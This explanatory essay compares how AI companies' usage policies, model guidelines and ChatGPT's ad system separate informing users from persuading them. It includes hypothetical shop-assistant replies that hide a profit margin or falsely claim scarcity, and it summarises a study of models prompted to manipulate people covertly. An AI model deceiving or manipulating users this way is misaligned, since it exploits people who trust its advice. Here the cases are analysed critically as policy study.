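# Where Companies Draw the Line Between Informing and Persuading in Deployed AI

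## What separates informing from persuading when an AI does the talking?

An AI assistant is a chat program built on a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text how to reply in ordinary language. People ask assistants for facts, explanations and advice about what to buy. Businesses use the same technology to sell. Shops put assistants on their websites, marketing departments use them to draft campaigns, and some general-purpose assistants now carry advertisements. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in January 2026 that it would test ads there. By March it planned to show them to every free and low-cost user in the United States, according to Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for the NAI, an advertising-industry body.

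AI companies, regulators and trade bodies have written rules meant to keep answers separate from selling, and engineers have built features that separate the two, such as a labelled box for ads outside the answer. Here, "the line" between informing and persuading means one of these rules or features, not a vague sense that a chatbot is being pushy.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating, deceiving

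Informing is giving a person facts, comparisons or reasoning that help answer their question. Persuading is trying to move a person towards a belief or choice that the speaker, or someone paying the speaker, wants. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people (deliberately causing them to believe something false), exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement.

Researchers at Google DeepMind draw the boundaries in nearly the same way. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and treat manipulation as the harmful part of it. They contrast manipulation with "rational persuasion", where the speaker is open about the goal and the person is persuaded only if the evidence survives their scrutiny.

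Philosophers have had more trouble defining manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to all of them. For example, defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging, which people notice, and defining it as trickery excludes peer pressure. The entry also makes a point relevant to selling, that exaggerating an option's merits probably works best when the listener wrongly believes the speaker means to give objective advice.

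*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of deception under which a system can deceive through true statements or strategic omission. The definition distinguishes deceiving from persuading by whether the system operates as though what it promotes were true.

The outer categories are reasonably clear, but informing and persuading are harder to separate because a single true sentence can do both. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007) recounts a long disagreement among economists over whether advertising mainly persuades or mainly informs. The evidence suggests that the mix varies with the kind of ad. *Information content of advertising* (posted in 2025) reports that comparative ads, which set a product against its rivals, contain significantly more information than ads that only praise the product. Comparative ads are plainly meant to sell,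 but they are also more useful to the reader.

Honest evidence can strongly influence people when the persuader chooses which evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses how to investigate, but he must by law report whatever he finds.

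If the prosecutor's investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. He does best with a less precise investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge then convicts all 60, although half are innocent and she knows exactly how and why he designed the investigation.

A vacuum cleaner seller could use the prosecutor's method. If 30 customers in 100 would be better off with the expensive model, a well-designed product quiz could recommend it to those 30 and to 30 others without saying anything false. Each of the 60 would still have an even chance of being well advised. Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply the reasoning to sellers who offer free trials. Their judge is better protected than most shoppers, though, because she knows how the prosecutor designed the test and he can't hide the result.

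### The parties, and where a line can go

Four parties matter to this distinction. The AI developer trains and supplies the model. The deployer is the business that offers it to people, such as a shop or a bank, usually with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The advertiser pays for a message or product to appear. The user is the person asking.

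Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave calls deployers "operators". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about its equivalent document, calls them "developers" and calls OpenAI the "platform". Both companies generally rank the deployer's instructions above the user's, though Anthropic adds that users have some entitlements that operators cannot override. So when a customer asks a shop's assistant a question, the model interprets it in light of the instructions the shop has already given it.

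One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, runs the service and sells the ad space. A shop with its own assistant is a deployer and, in effect, its own advertiser.

A rule-maker can draw a line in any of three places:

- **What the tool will write for a customer.** A firm asks a model for fundraising letters or product copy. The people it hopes to persuade are not in the conversation, and the firm knows perfectly well that it has ordered persuasion. Developers govern this mainly through usage policies, their contract rules on what customers may do with the models.
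- **How an assistant speaks to a user when its deployer has something to sell.** Here the person on the receiving end is asking for help. OpenAI's rules let deployers customise tone and content but forbid them to present the assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.
- **How paid placements sit beside answers.** A sponsored placement is a product or message that appears because someone paid for it. As of May 2026 the major documented systems labelled their ads and kept them visibly separate from the answer, as Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found. OpenAI also promises that ads do not influence what ChatGPT answers, a commitment that goes by the name of answer independence.

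A company can restrict persuasion in one setting and allow it in another without contradicting itself. For example, it might let a model write "the quietest vacuum in its class" for a poster but forbid it from using the slogan when giving advice.

### Four tests

Rules on selling tend to rest on one of four questions: who paid, what the message is for, what methods it uses, and how it affects the person's choice.

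Payment is the easiest difference to check. In May 2023, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, wrote that generative AI output should clearly distinguish organic from paid content, and that people should know if a reply steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. But payment is only one way money can shape an answer. Qiu and Mei separate advertising that outsiders buy from a platform, a platform's favouring of its own products, where no outsider pays anything, and third parties' planting of text to sway the model without the platform's help. They argue that the first calls for disclosure, the second for competition law and the third for platform security.

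A regulator applies the purpose test by looking at whose aims a message serves. The FTC came close to this test in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. Under that statement, a company that steers its AI away from objectives "set by or reasonably expected by users" is likely to be deceiving them (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC would generally treat accidental errors more leniently than deliberate steering, so two equally wrong answers could have different legal consequences. The statement is only a proposal, and it is aimed at undisclosed ideological goals, so its reach over ordinary salesmanship is uncertain. Industry bodies that write advertising codes face a related question when they decide which messages count as advertisements.

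The means test concerns how a speaker tries to influence someone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, contrasts reasons that a person can consciously weigh with influence that hides the speaker's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. A speaker who uses the second kind of influence fails the test even if nobody is persuaded.

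The effect test instead looks at what happens to the person. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The FTC's staff likewise wrote in 2023 that manipulation can be unlawful when it leads people to act against their intended goals.

Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an AI model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded in influencing people. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, then either read information cards or chatted for at least five turns with a Google model that had a covert goal. In some chats the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics,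 and in others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They then counted the manipulative tactics and measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour had moved. The results suggest that a rule against manipulative tactics alone will miss some effective influence, while a rule that applies only after people have been influenced will allow many failed attempts at manipulation.

### One question about a vacuum cleaner

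Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant, "Which vacuum cleaner suits a small flat?" The shop stocks two cordless models, both light and small enough to fit behind a door. One sells for £130 and earns the shop £15. The other sells for £300, earns the shop £90, and is quieter. The assistant might give any of four replies.

In Reply A, the AI compares the models by weight, noise, storage and price, and points out that the cheaper one will do for most small flats. In Reply B, it recommends the £300 model, truthfully describing it as light, quiet and easy to store, and tells the customer that the shop earns more on it. In Reply C, it makes the same recommendation for the same reasons but does not mention the margin. In Reply D, it repeats Reply C and adds the false claim that there are "only two left".

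| | Who paid? | What is it for? | What means does it use? | What does it do to the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply A** | No outsider | Answering the question, in a shop that hopes for a sale | Facts and reasons | Helps the customer choose by need |
| **Reply B** | No outsider; the shop's own interest is in the open | Selling the £300 model | An open recommendation | May steer, but the customer can discount it |
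| **Reply C** | No outsider; the shop's own interest is hidden | Selling the £300 model | True reasons and an omission | May steer, with less to put the customer on guard |
| **Reply D** | As Reply C | Selling the £300 model | A lie that creates urgency | May also hurry the customer past comparing |

If "who paid" means an outside advertiser, the test gives the same result for all of these replies. If the manufacturer paid the shop a commission on each £300 model, B, C and D would all become paid recommendations, though the customer would read exactly the same words in C and D. A rule-maker could widen the test to cover the shop's own margin, but it would then apply to much of ordinary shopkeeping as well as to C.

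The purpose test groups Reply B, which is candid, with Reply D, which contains a lie. Applied strictly, it also catches Reply A, because every shop installs an assistant at least partly for commercial reasons. The means test handles Reply D better. D fails on any of the philosophers' main accounts because it tricks and pressures the customer and interferes with sensible deliberation. False urgency is also a textbook dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, and consumer law has its own rules for those. Yet even Reply D might pass the effect test if the customer had already decided to buy the £300 model that afternoon.

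Reply C is the hard one to judge because every word about the vacuum cleaner is true. Whether it is manipulative depends on whether the customer takes the assistant for a neutral adviser, and so on where the conversation happens. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people use what they know of sellers' goals and tactics to cope with attempts to persuade them, and *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes that article as having only grown in importance since. On a shop's own website, under the shop's name, a customer may well assume that the assistant wants to sell and trust its advice less. The customer would not have that suspicion of a general-purpose assistant working on commission, so Reply C looks tolerable on the shop's website but close to deceptive from the general-purpose assistant.

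Reply B deals with this by supplying the missing fact, but it tells the customer about the shop's motive and nothing about the £130 model, so it helps less with the actual question than Reply A does. Customers also have to notice the disclosure. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains that under the FTC's proposal a company could reduce its legal risk by disclosing, but only if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what people expect and is not in the terms of service. Whether shoppers notice such disclosures, or act on them, is a question for experiments.

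### Why generated text makes it harder

Snyder observes that on an ordinary web page, the article exists before the reader arrives and the advertisements form a separate layer around it. Readers have therefore learned roughly where one stops and the other starts. An AI assistant writes its reply on the spot for one person, in the manner of an adviser. The same system picks the products, words the advice and adapts both to what the user has revealed about their budget or bad back. Commercial influence can enter at any of those steps, even if the reply names no product. Qiu and Mei give the example of a treadmill manufacturer paying for the advice that you should invest in a good treadmill. Because that advice mentions no brand, there is no obvious place to put a "sponsored" label.

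Their proposal is to measure influence by comparison. Write x for the product, u for the user's preferences, c for the conversation and π for the commercial intervention, such as a line in the system prompt favouring the £300 model. The influence is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

the probability that x is recommended or chosen with the intervention in place, minus the probability without it. If the shop's assistant recommends the £300 model to 70 in 100 customers with small flats, and would recommend it to 20 in 100 with that line deleted, the influence on its recommendations is 50 percentage points. The shop could run that comparison in an afternoon. The customer has one reply on the screen and no way of knowing what the assistant would have written without the instruction.

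## What do AI companies let their customers do to persuade people?

A shop that adds a line favouring the £300 vacuum cleaner to its system prompt has already agreed to the AI developer's usage policy, which sets rules for what it may do with the model. The policy covers both the assistant on the shop's website and the posters and emails the shop asks the model to write. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a second document describing how the model itself should behave when a business's wishes conflict with a user's needs.

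### Six usage policies side by side

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, eight days after the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Google last modified its much shorter *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct for the AI services it sells to businesses dates from 1 April 2025. xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026), and the current text took effect on 14 August 2026.

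Meta works differently because it lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own machines. Each model comes with its own rules, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Customers of Meta's newer hosted service agree to separate terms, which Meta updated in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* also lists separate terms for advertisers in ChatGPT.

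The table sets out the relevant clauses. The date beside each company's name applies to every entry in its row.

| Policy and date | Marketing copy | Campaigning and lobbying | Deception and manipulation | Fake reviews and personas | Saying that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | No clause | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Bans uses that "manipulate or deceive people" or exploit their vulnerabilities | Bans impersonation, deceit and spam | No specific clause; the bans on deceit and impersonation apply |
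| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | No clause | No general ban; bans false political content and mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin | Bans "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" that impair decision-making | Bans fake reviews, fake accounts and invented media outlets | Consumer chatbots must disclose it at the start of each chat or in the interface |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | No clause | No general ban; bans misleading claims about democratic processes "in order to deceive" | Bans frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions" | Bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive; no mention of reviews | Bans claiming that a human alone made the content, in order to deceive |
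| Microsoft, 1 April 2025 | Bans false advertising | No general ban; bans deceptive election content and simulating politicians' voices or images | Bans deception, harmful subliminal techniques and exploiting vulnerable people | Bans fake accounts and automated inauthentic activity | Customers must disclose AI output so that users are unlikely to mistake it for a person's |
| Meta, April 2025 | No clause | No clause | Bans fraud and disinformation | Bans fake reviews and other false engagement | Bans presenting output as human-made |
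| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | No clause | No clause | Bans defrauding and scamming | Bans fake accounts and misrepresented endorsements | Bans "not being transparent regarding your use of AI" |

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. The researchers found that Anthropic's were the most extensive and that Google's gave few specifics. They also complained that terms are often both very specific and vague, so people have to guess what a company meant. Anthropic's terms may have seemed the most extensive partly because the researchers listed its clauses first and then checked the other companies against them. The paper's summary table lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as all having rules against undermining democratic processes, but OpenAI is now far stricter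 than the other two on ordinary campaigning.

### Selling, manipulation and politics

The six companies appear to allow ordinary selling, ban manipulation and restrict political persuasion. They do allow selling, though mostly because their policies contain so little about it. None of them prohibits a business from having a model write that a vacuum cleaner is light, quiet and a bargain, as long as those claims are true. Only Microsoft mentions advertising, and only to ban false advertising. Anthropic comes closest to expressly permitting selling when it explains that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business".

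The existing limits apply to particular goods, buyers and tricks. OpenAI bans real-money gambling and the promotion of age-restricted goods to minors. Anthropic treats a personalised recommendation to buy a specific investment as high-risk, so a qualified person has to review it before it reaches the customer. Recommendations for ordinary products, such as a vacuum cleaner, don't need this review.

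OpenAI also bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. Read literally, the ban would cover a shop that sorts its customers into bargain hunters and gadget lovers before writing to them. OpenAI's examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes, which suggests that the ban is aimed at more serious practices, but OpenAI doesn't say where the boundary is.

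Fake reviews are the clearest case of a commercial trick that developers explicitly forbid. An early version of Anthropic's policy banned "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews", and Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for the older Llama 3 model has the same clause as the one for Llama 4. Since November 2026, Anthropic has also forbidden customers from seeding the sources that search engines and AI systems use with material that misrepresents its origin. For example, a vacuum cleaner maker may not use Claude to build ten supposedly independent review sites that all praise the same machine, though it may publish the same praise on its own site under its own name. This contract rule covers the kind of influence that Qiu and Mei treated as a matter for platform security.

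The companies' rules agree less on manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft ban manipulating people, while Google, Meta and SpaceXSI ban various forms of deceit instead. A rule against deceit would be hard to apply to a sales assistant that wore down a lonely customer with guilt but told no lies. Four of Google's five clauses on misleading conduct are also limited to intentional deceit, because they contain the words "in order to deceive".

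The three companies that ban manipulation hardly define it. OpenAI uses the word without defining it. Anthropic's clause is partly circular, since "manipulative" is one of the techniques it lists, but it usefully requires that the technique distort behaviour by impairing decision-making. Microsoft's rules are the most specific and also the narrowest. They define subliminal techniques as signals beyond a normal person's range of perception, and ban them where the customer intends to distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way. A separate clause on exploiting age, disability or a person's social or economic situation applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. That is close to the wording of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and Microsoft says it designed the code to align better with such regulation.

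In the vacuum cleaner example, Reply D invents "only two left" to hurry the buyer, which conflicts with OpenAI's ban on deceit, Anthropic's ban on deceptive techniques and Microsoft's ban on deliberate misinformation. Reply C is true throughout but hides the shop's larger margin, and it doesn't clearly break any of the six policies. The nearest clause is Anthropic's, which forbids customers to conceal the sponsorship of messages meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". Although a shopper makes a decision, the words around that phrase suggest voters and ministers, and a shop that promotes its own stock has no outside sponsor to conceal.

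The disclosure rules don't cover Reply C either. Anthropic's policy requires the shop to tell customers that its assistant is an AI, but not that it is Claude. Microsoft asks for something similar, and SpaceXSI asks for openness in general terms. None of the six companies explicitly requires the shop to reveal that the AI has instructions to favor the more expensive model, even though that would be useful for customers to know.

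Anthropic has loosened its rules for written material. Until November 2026, it counted automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, and required human review and a notice that AI had been involved. Its new list of high-risk uses no longer includes such content, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land.

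The pattern does not hold for politics, because only OpenAI restricts political persuasion as such. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that interprets the usage policy, defines campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale that argue, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign manager may ask ChatGPT to edit a speech that the candidate will deliver, or to brainstorm slogans for a person to use. The manager may not have it write a different email for each group of voters, even if somebody checks every version before it goes out. The manager also may not use it to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a public chatbot that speaks for the campaign. The restrictions apply to everyone, including volunteers with no formal role.

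Google and Microsoft have no such ban. Their policies allow campaign emails, like advertisements, as long as they are honest. Microsoft's code also covers its Azure service for OpenAI's models, so a campaign could face different rules for much the same model depending on whether it rents the model from Microsoft or OpenAI.

### The same technique, judged by its subject

Suppose a marketing agency uses a model to write forty versions of an email, one for each type of recipient. The emails sell vacuum cleaners in the first week and ask people to vote for a ballot measure on school funding in the second. The agency uses the same software and the same method of sorting people for both campaigns, and every sentence is true. OpenAI bans the second campaign outright but has no specific ban on the first, leaving aside its broad clause on profiling.

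OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This reason doesn't depend on political emails being more deceptive than commercial ones. There are also other reasons to treat the two differently. A customer who regrets buying a vacuum cleaner can often return it, but voters have to live with an election result for years. Consumer law and advertising regulators also give shoppers some protection, even if an AI developer says little about advertising.

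The objection to rules based on subject is that if the worry is about technique, the rule should cover the technique. If it is unfair to sort people by temperament and write to each type's weak spot, it is hard to see why it should become fair when the product is a payday loan. A subject rule also restricts honest speech. OpenAI's ban hurts a candidate who can't afford copywriters more than a rival with a staff of them, and it deprives voters of accurate emails they would have received.

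A rule that depends on the subject can also treat opposing sides of a debate differently. An energy company's campaign to improve the public's view of gas seems to fall outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning, because it doesn't argue for a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. It might come under the ban on lobbying if the company aimed it at legislators. An environmental group that responded with emails supporting a ballot measure on drilling would be campaigning.

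Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the company had once used a broad subject rule because AI-generated content posed unknown risks to democratic processes. Users then told the company that the rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem with its condition about scale, which lets a person write a single speech or essay.

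I think it is fair to both sides to say that their disagreement rests on whether mass political persuasion does damage even when it is honest.

If it does, OpenAI's line is sensible. But if the damage comes from lies and hidden senders, Anthropic's approach targets it more directly, without restricting honest campaigners.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules moved

OpenAI once judged commercial tools by subject too. In a changelog entry dated 26 February 2021, it clarified that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. At the time, OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live, and its guidelines listed both uses it would almost always approve and uses it disallowed.

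The restrictions then loosened in stages. In January 2022 OpenAI simplified its guidelines on copywriting and on writing and editing articles. The changelog has only one line on this, so it is hard to tell whether the rules became more permissive or just shorter. On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, provided they complied with its policies, and described the new approach as based on outcomes. On 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

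OpenAI merged its rules on use cases and content into one set of usage policies in February 2023, and added guidance for particular services in January 2024. Since 29 October 2025, a single set has covered all its products. The current policies have the same clauses on manipulation, deceit, campaigning and lobbying as that version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on model training, young people, high-stakes uses, national security and resellers, but none on persuasion.

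OpenAI used to forbid tools that write tweets for shops, and now treats them as ordinary. It once judged customers by the kind of product they were building, and now mostly judges them by what they do with it. Political campaigning is one of the few areas where it still bans whole kinds of tool, such as campaign chatbots, however truthful they are. The changelog gives little explanation for any of this, and doesn't show whether commercial pressure played a part.

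Anthropic started with a stricter rule on politics and has relaxed it twice. Under the version that took effect in June 2024, customers could not "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" or lobby officials. The clause on advocacy had no condition about scale, so read literally it covered a student's article in favour of bicycle lanes.

On 15 September 2025, Anthropic replaced the broad ban with narrower bans on deceptive uses, uses that disrupt democratic processes, and voter targeting. The rules on voter targeting prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo compared the two versions of the policy and found that the November 2026 version no longer contains this prohibition. The usage policies now allow a campaign to get forty truthful versions of a fundraising letter from Claude but not from ChatGPT.

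Anthropic has replaced its old rules on political content with more emphasis on deception by anyone. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that the company had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section combines those bans and applies to deceptive activity "whether political or commercial". A fake grassroots movement for a brand now breaks the same clause as one for a senator, which answers much of the objection that the rules judge a technique by its subject.

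### What a business may tell the model to do

Besides setting rules for customers, AI companies write guidance for the model itself, because it has to decide within seconds whether to follow a particular instruction. OpenAI's guidance is the Model Spec, which it has revised repeatedly since 2024. Anthropic's is a long document called Claude's constitution, a version of which it published in January 2026.

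The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's fixed rules above instructions from deployers and users, and it sets defaults that either can change. Anthropic compares a deployer to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, and should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. The shop's system prompt illustrates this line by line.

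Both companies let a business limit what its assistant will discuss. A retailer with an obvious commercial motive might tell it, "Talk only about the vacuum cleaners we sell." If a customer asks about a rival's machine, Claude should still say that it can't help with that, so the customer knows to look elsewhere.

Anthropic lets customers give Claude an invented persona, for example with the prompt "Your name is Robin, and these instructions are confidential." Claude may decline to repeat its instructions, but it should not pretend that it has none, and it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

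The instruction "Recommend the £300 model first" has a plausible business reason, since shops have long put their profitable lines at eye level, but an assistant could mislead customers in carrying it out. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not create a false impression, even through true statements or selective framing. OpenAI similarly bans posing as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. Reply C is therefore defensible if the assistant is plainly the shop's salesperson, but it becomes a violation if the system prompt also tells the assistant to call itself an impartial adviser.

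Neither company requires the assistant to volunteer the shop's profit margin. Anthropic wants Claude to offer useful information unprompted, but accepts that a deployer's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. If a customer asks directly whether the shop earns more on the £300 model, Claude could decline to discuss it but could not falsely say "no".

A shop may not instruct Claude to tell customers that only two of an item are left if this is untrue. Anthropic lists false urgency, along with exploiting emotions and making threats, among the forms of manipulation that no deployer can order. More generally, a business may limit or adjust the help Claude gives users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

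The constitution also gets closer to a definition of manipulation than any of the six usage policies. It describes manipulation as influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency, and it allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only where they are accurate and relevant. It also offers a rough check: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This check works well for Reply C, because an assistant that would be comfortable adding that the shop makes more on the product is probably selling fairly.

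These honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts to the person it is talking to. Persuasive writing on request doesn't count as lying, because the customer who asked for it knows it is meant to persuade. Claude still has to consider separately whether the writing would harm its readers, but this leaves plenty of room for ordinary advertising.

OpenAI's Model Spec reflects some of the company's special concern about politics. The 2025 versions let a model write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material that manipulates a particular person or demographic group by exploiting their characteristics. They also forbid the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. This rule matters because OpenAI deploys ChatGPT itself, so no other company's rules apply there.

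### How the companies enforce their rules

A business that breaks a usage policy risks losing access to the model. Anthropic may warn a customer, or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. Rijo points out that since November 2026 Anthropic can do so when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version of its policy required it to have learned of one. OpenAI customers can appeal. SpaceXSI threatens suspension or termination, and Microsoft reserves the right to withdraw a service at its sole discretion.

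Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, according to its support page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic uses automated classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, to look for breaches of its election rules. Microsoft leaves much of the work to its customers, who must test their applications, control their inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report abuse. Meta can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded, so it depends on outsiders to report misuse.

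Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives one indication of how often people try to break the company's political rules. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. That is about five conversations if the share applies to the whole sample. Anthropic's ban on personalised voter targeting was still in force at the time, so the low number is not a result of the later relaxation.

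The figure is only partly reassuring because it covers chats on Claude.ai, the consumer app. A firm that wanted to write to a million voters would more likely connect its own software to the model. The figure also includes only the violations that Anthropic's method could recognise.

There is even less evidence on commercial persuasion. Anthropic has reported commercial firms running fake accounts, so it does find some cases. The six policies contain no figures for how many customers the companies have warned or cut off for deceptive selling. A written ban can also do little in practice. Davidson and colleagues report that Grok users kept making sexualised images of real women and children after xAI said it would suspend people for it. Users made at least 20,000 such images in the weeks after 25 December 2025. Those images were public and easy to recognise. A slanted recommendation for a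 vacuum cleaner is harder to spot because it looks like any other recommendation.

Even a plain lie can be hard for an AI developer to detect. A classifier could easily find "only two left" in a shop's system prompt, but it could not check how many vacuum cleaners were in the stockroom. If the shop asked for a write-up of a happy customer's review, the classifier could not verify whether that customer existed. Monitoring works better on patterns, such as one account that produces hundreds of reviews in different voices, which is probably why Anthropic's newest rules concentrate on networks of accounts and sites.

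OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, Anthropic trains its models to follow its constitution, and both companies test the results. These documents carry no penalties, so their rules take effect only if the model refuses a deceptive instruction or declines to repeat a lie. The AI company may also close the account of a customer who writes a deceptive system prompt. Like the classifier, though, the model can't check whether a shop that claims to have two items left is telling the truth.

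## How do AI assistants keep paid placements apart from answers, and can outsiders check?

When a shop slants its own assistant, the AI developer can close the shop's account. No one can do the same to a developer that sells the advertising itself, as OpenAI does. ChatGPT's users therefore depend on the principles OpenAI has published and on how its engineers built the ad system.

### What OpenAI promises

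OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), set out five principles. Under answer independence, OpenAI commits to keeping ads from influencing answers, optimising answers for what is most helpful to the user, labelling every ad as sponsored and setting ads visually apart. Under conversation privacy, it promises that advertisers get only totals, such as views and clicks, and never see chats, memories or personal details. Users can also dismiss an ad, find out why they got it, delete their ad data and switch off personalisation. The other two principles, mission alignment and long-term value, are arguments for having ads at all, on the grounds that they pay for free access and that some people will find them useful.

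OpenAI shows ads only to logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. It excludes users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated subjects, such as health, mental health and politics. *How ChatGPT Ads Work* (2026), a guide for advertisers by the agency Top Growth Marketing, adds self-harm, child safety and temporary chats. In May the agency also listed image generation, but that exclusion has since ended. In October OpenAI announced a test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is making an image, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

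By keeping ads away from health questions, OpenAI gives up a lot of possible ad space. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) mentions an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans had recently used AI tools for health questions. Some questions are also hard to classify. "Which vacuum cleaner is best for a child with asthma?" is about both shopping and health, but OpenAI's software has to treat it as one or the other. The parent who asks can only infer which from whether an ad appears.

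### From a question to a sponsored box

OpenAI explained how its ad system works in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, dated 21 October 2026 on its *Engineering* page. EconoTimes summarised it the next day in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The earlier question, "Which vacuum cleaner suits a small flat?", can illustrate the steps, this time with someone on the Free tier asking ChatGPT.

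One system starts writing the answer, and another looks for ads. The second system turns the conversation into search queries, such as "quiet cordless vacuum small flat", and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. In a simplified example with only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns cleaning and one for how much it concerns food, the conversation might be (0.9, 0.1), a vacuum cleaner ad (0.8, 0.3) and a meal-kit ad (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.75 for the vacuum cleaner ad and 0.18 for the meal-kit ad, so the vacuum cleaner ad is the better match. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.

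ChatGPT had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Comparing every ad with every conversation would be slow, so OpenAI uses approximate-neighbour indexes, which arrange the ads in advance and let the system search only the likely ones. The system will occasionally miss a good match as a result.

OpenAI matches ads to conversations partly by using information the advertiser provides. *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, lists the ad's headline, description and landing page, along with "context hints" in which the advertiser describes suitable conversations. A hint can be up to 280 characters of ordinary language, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). A vacuum cleaner maker might write, "People moving into a small flat who want something quiet." Hints are not keywords, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee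 that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

To choose ads, OpenAI considers the subject and apparent intent of the user's current conversation. If personalisation is on, it also considers past chats and which ads the user has hidden or clicked. The information it uses varies by country and user settings.

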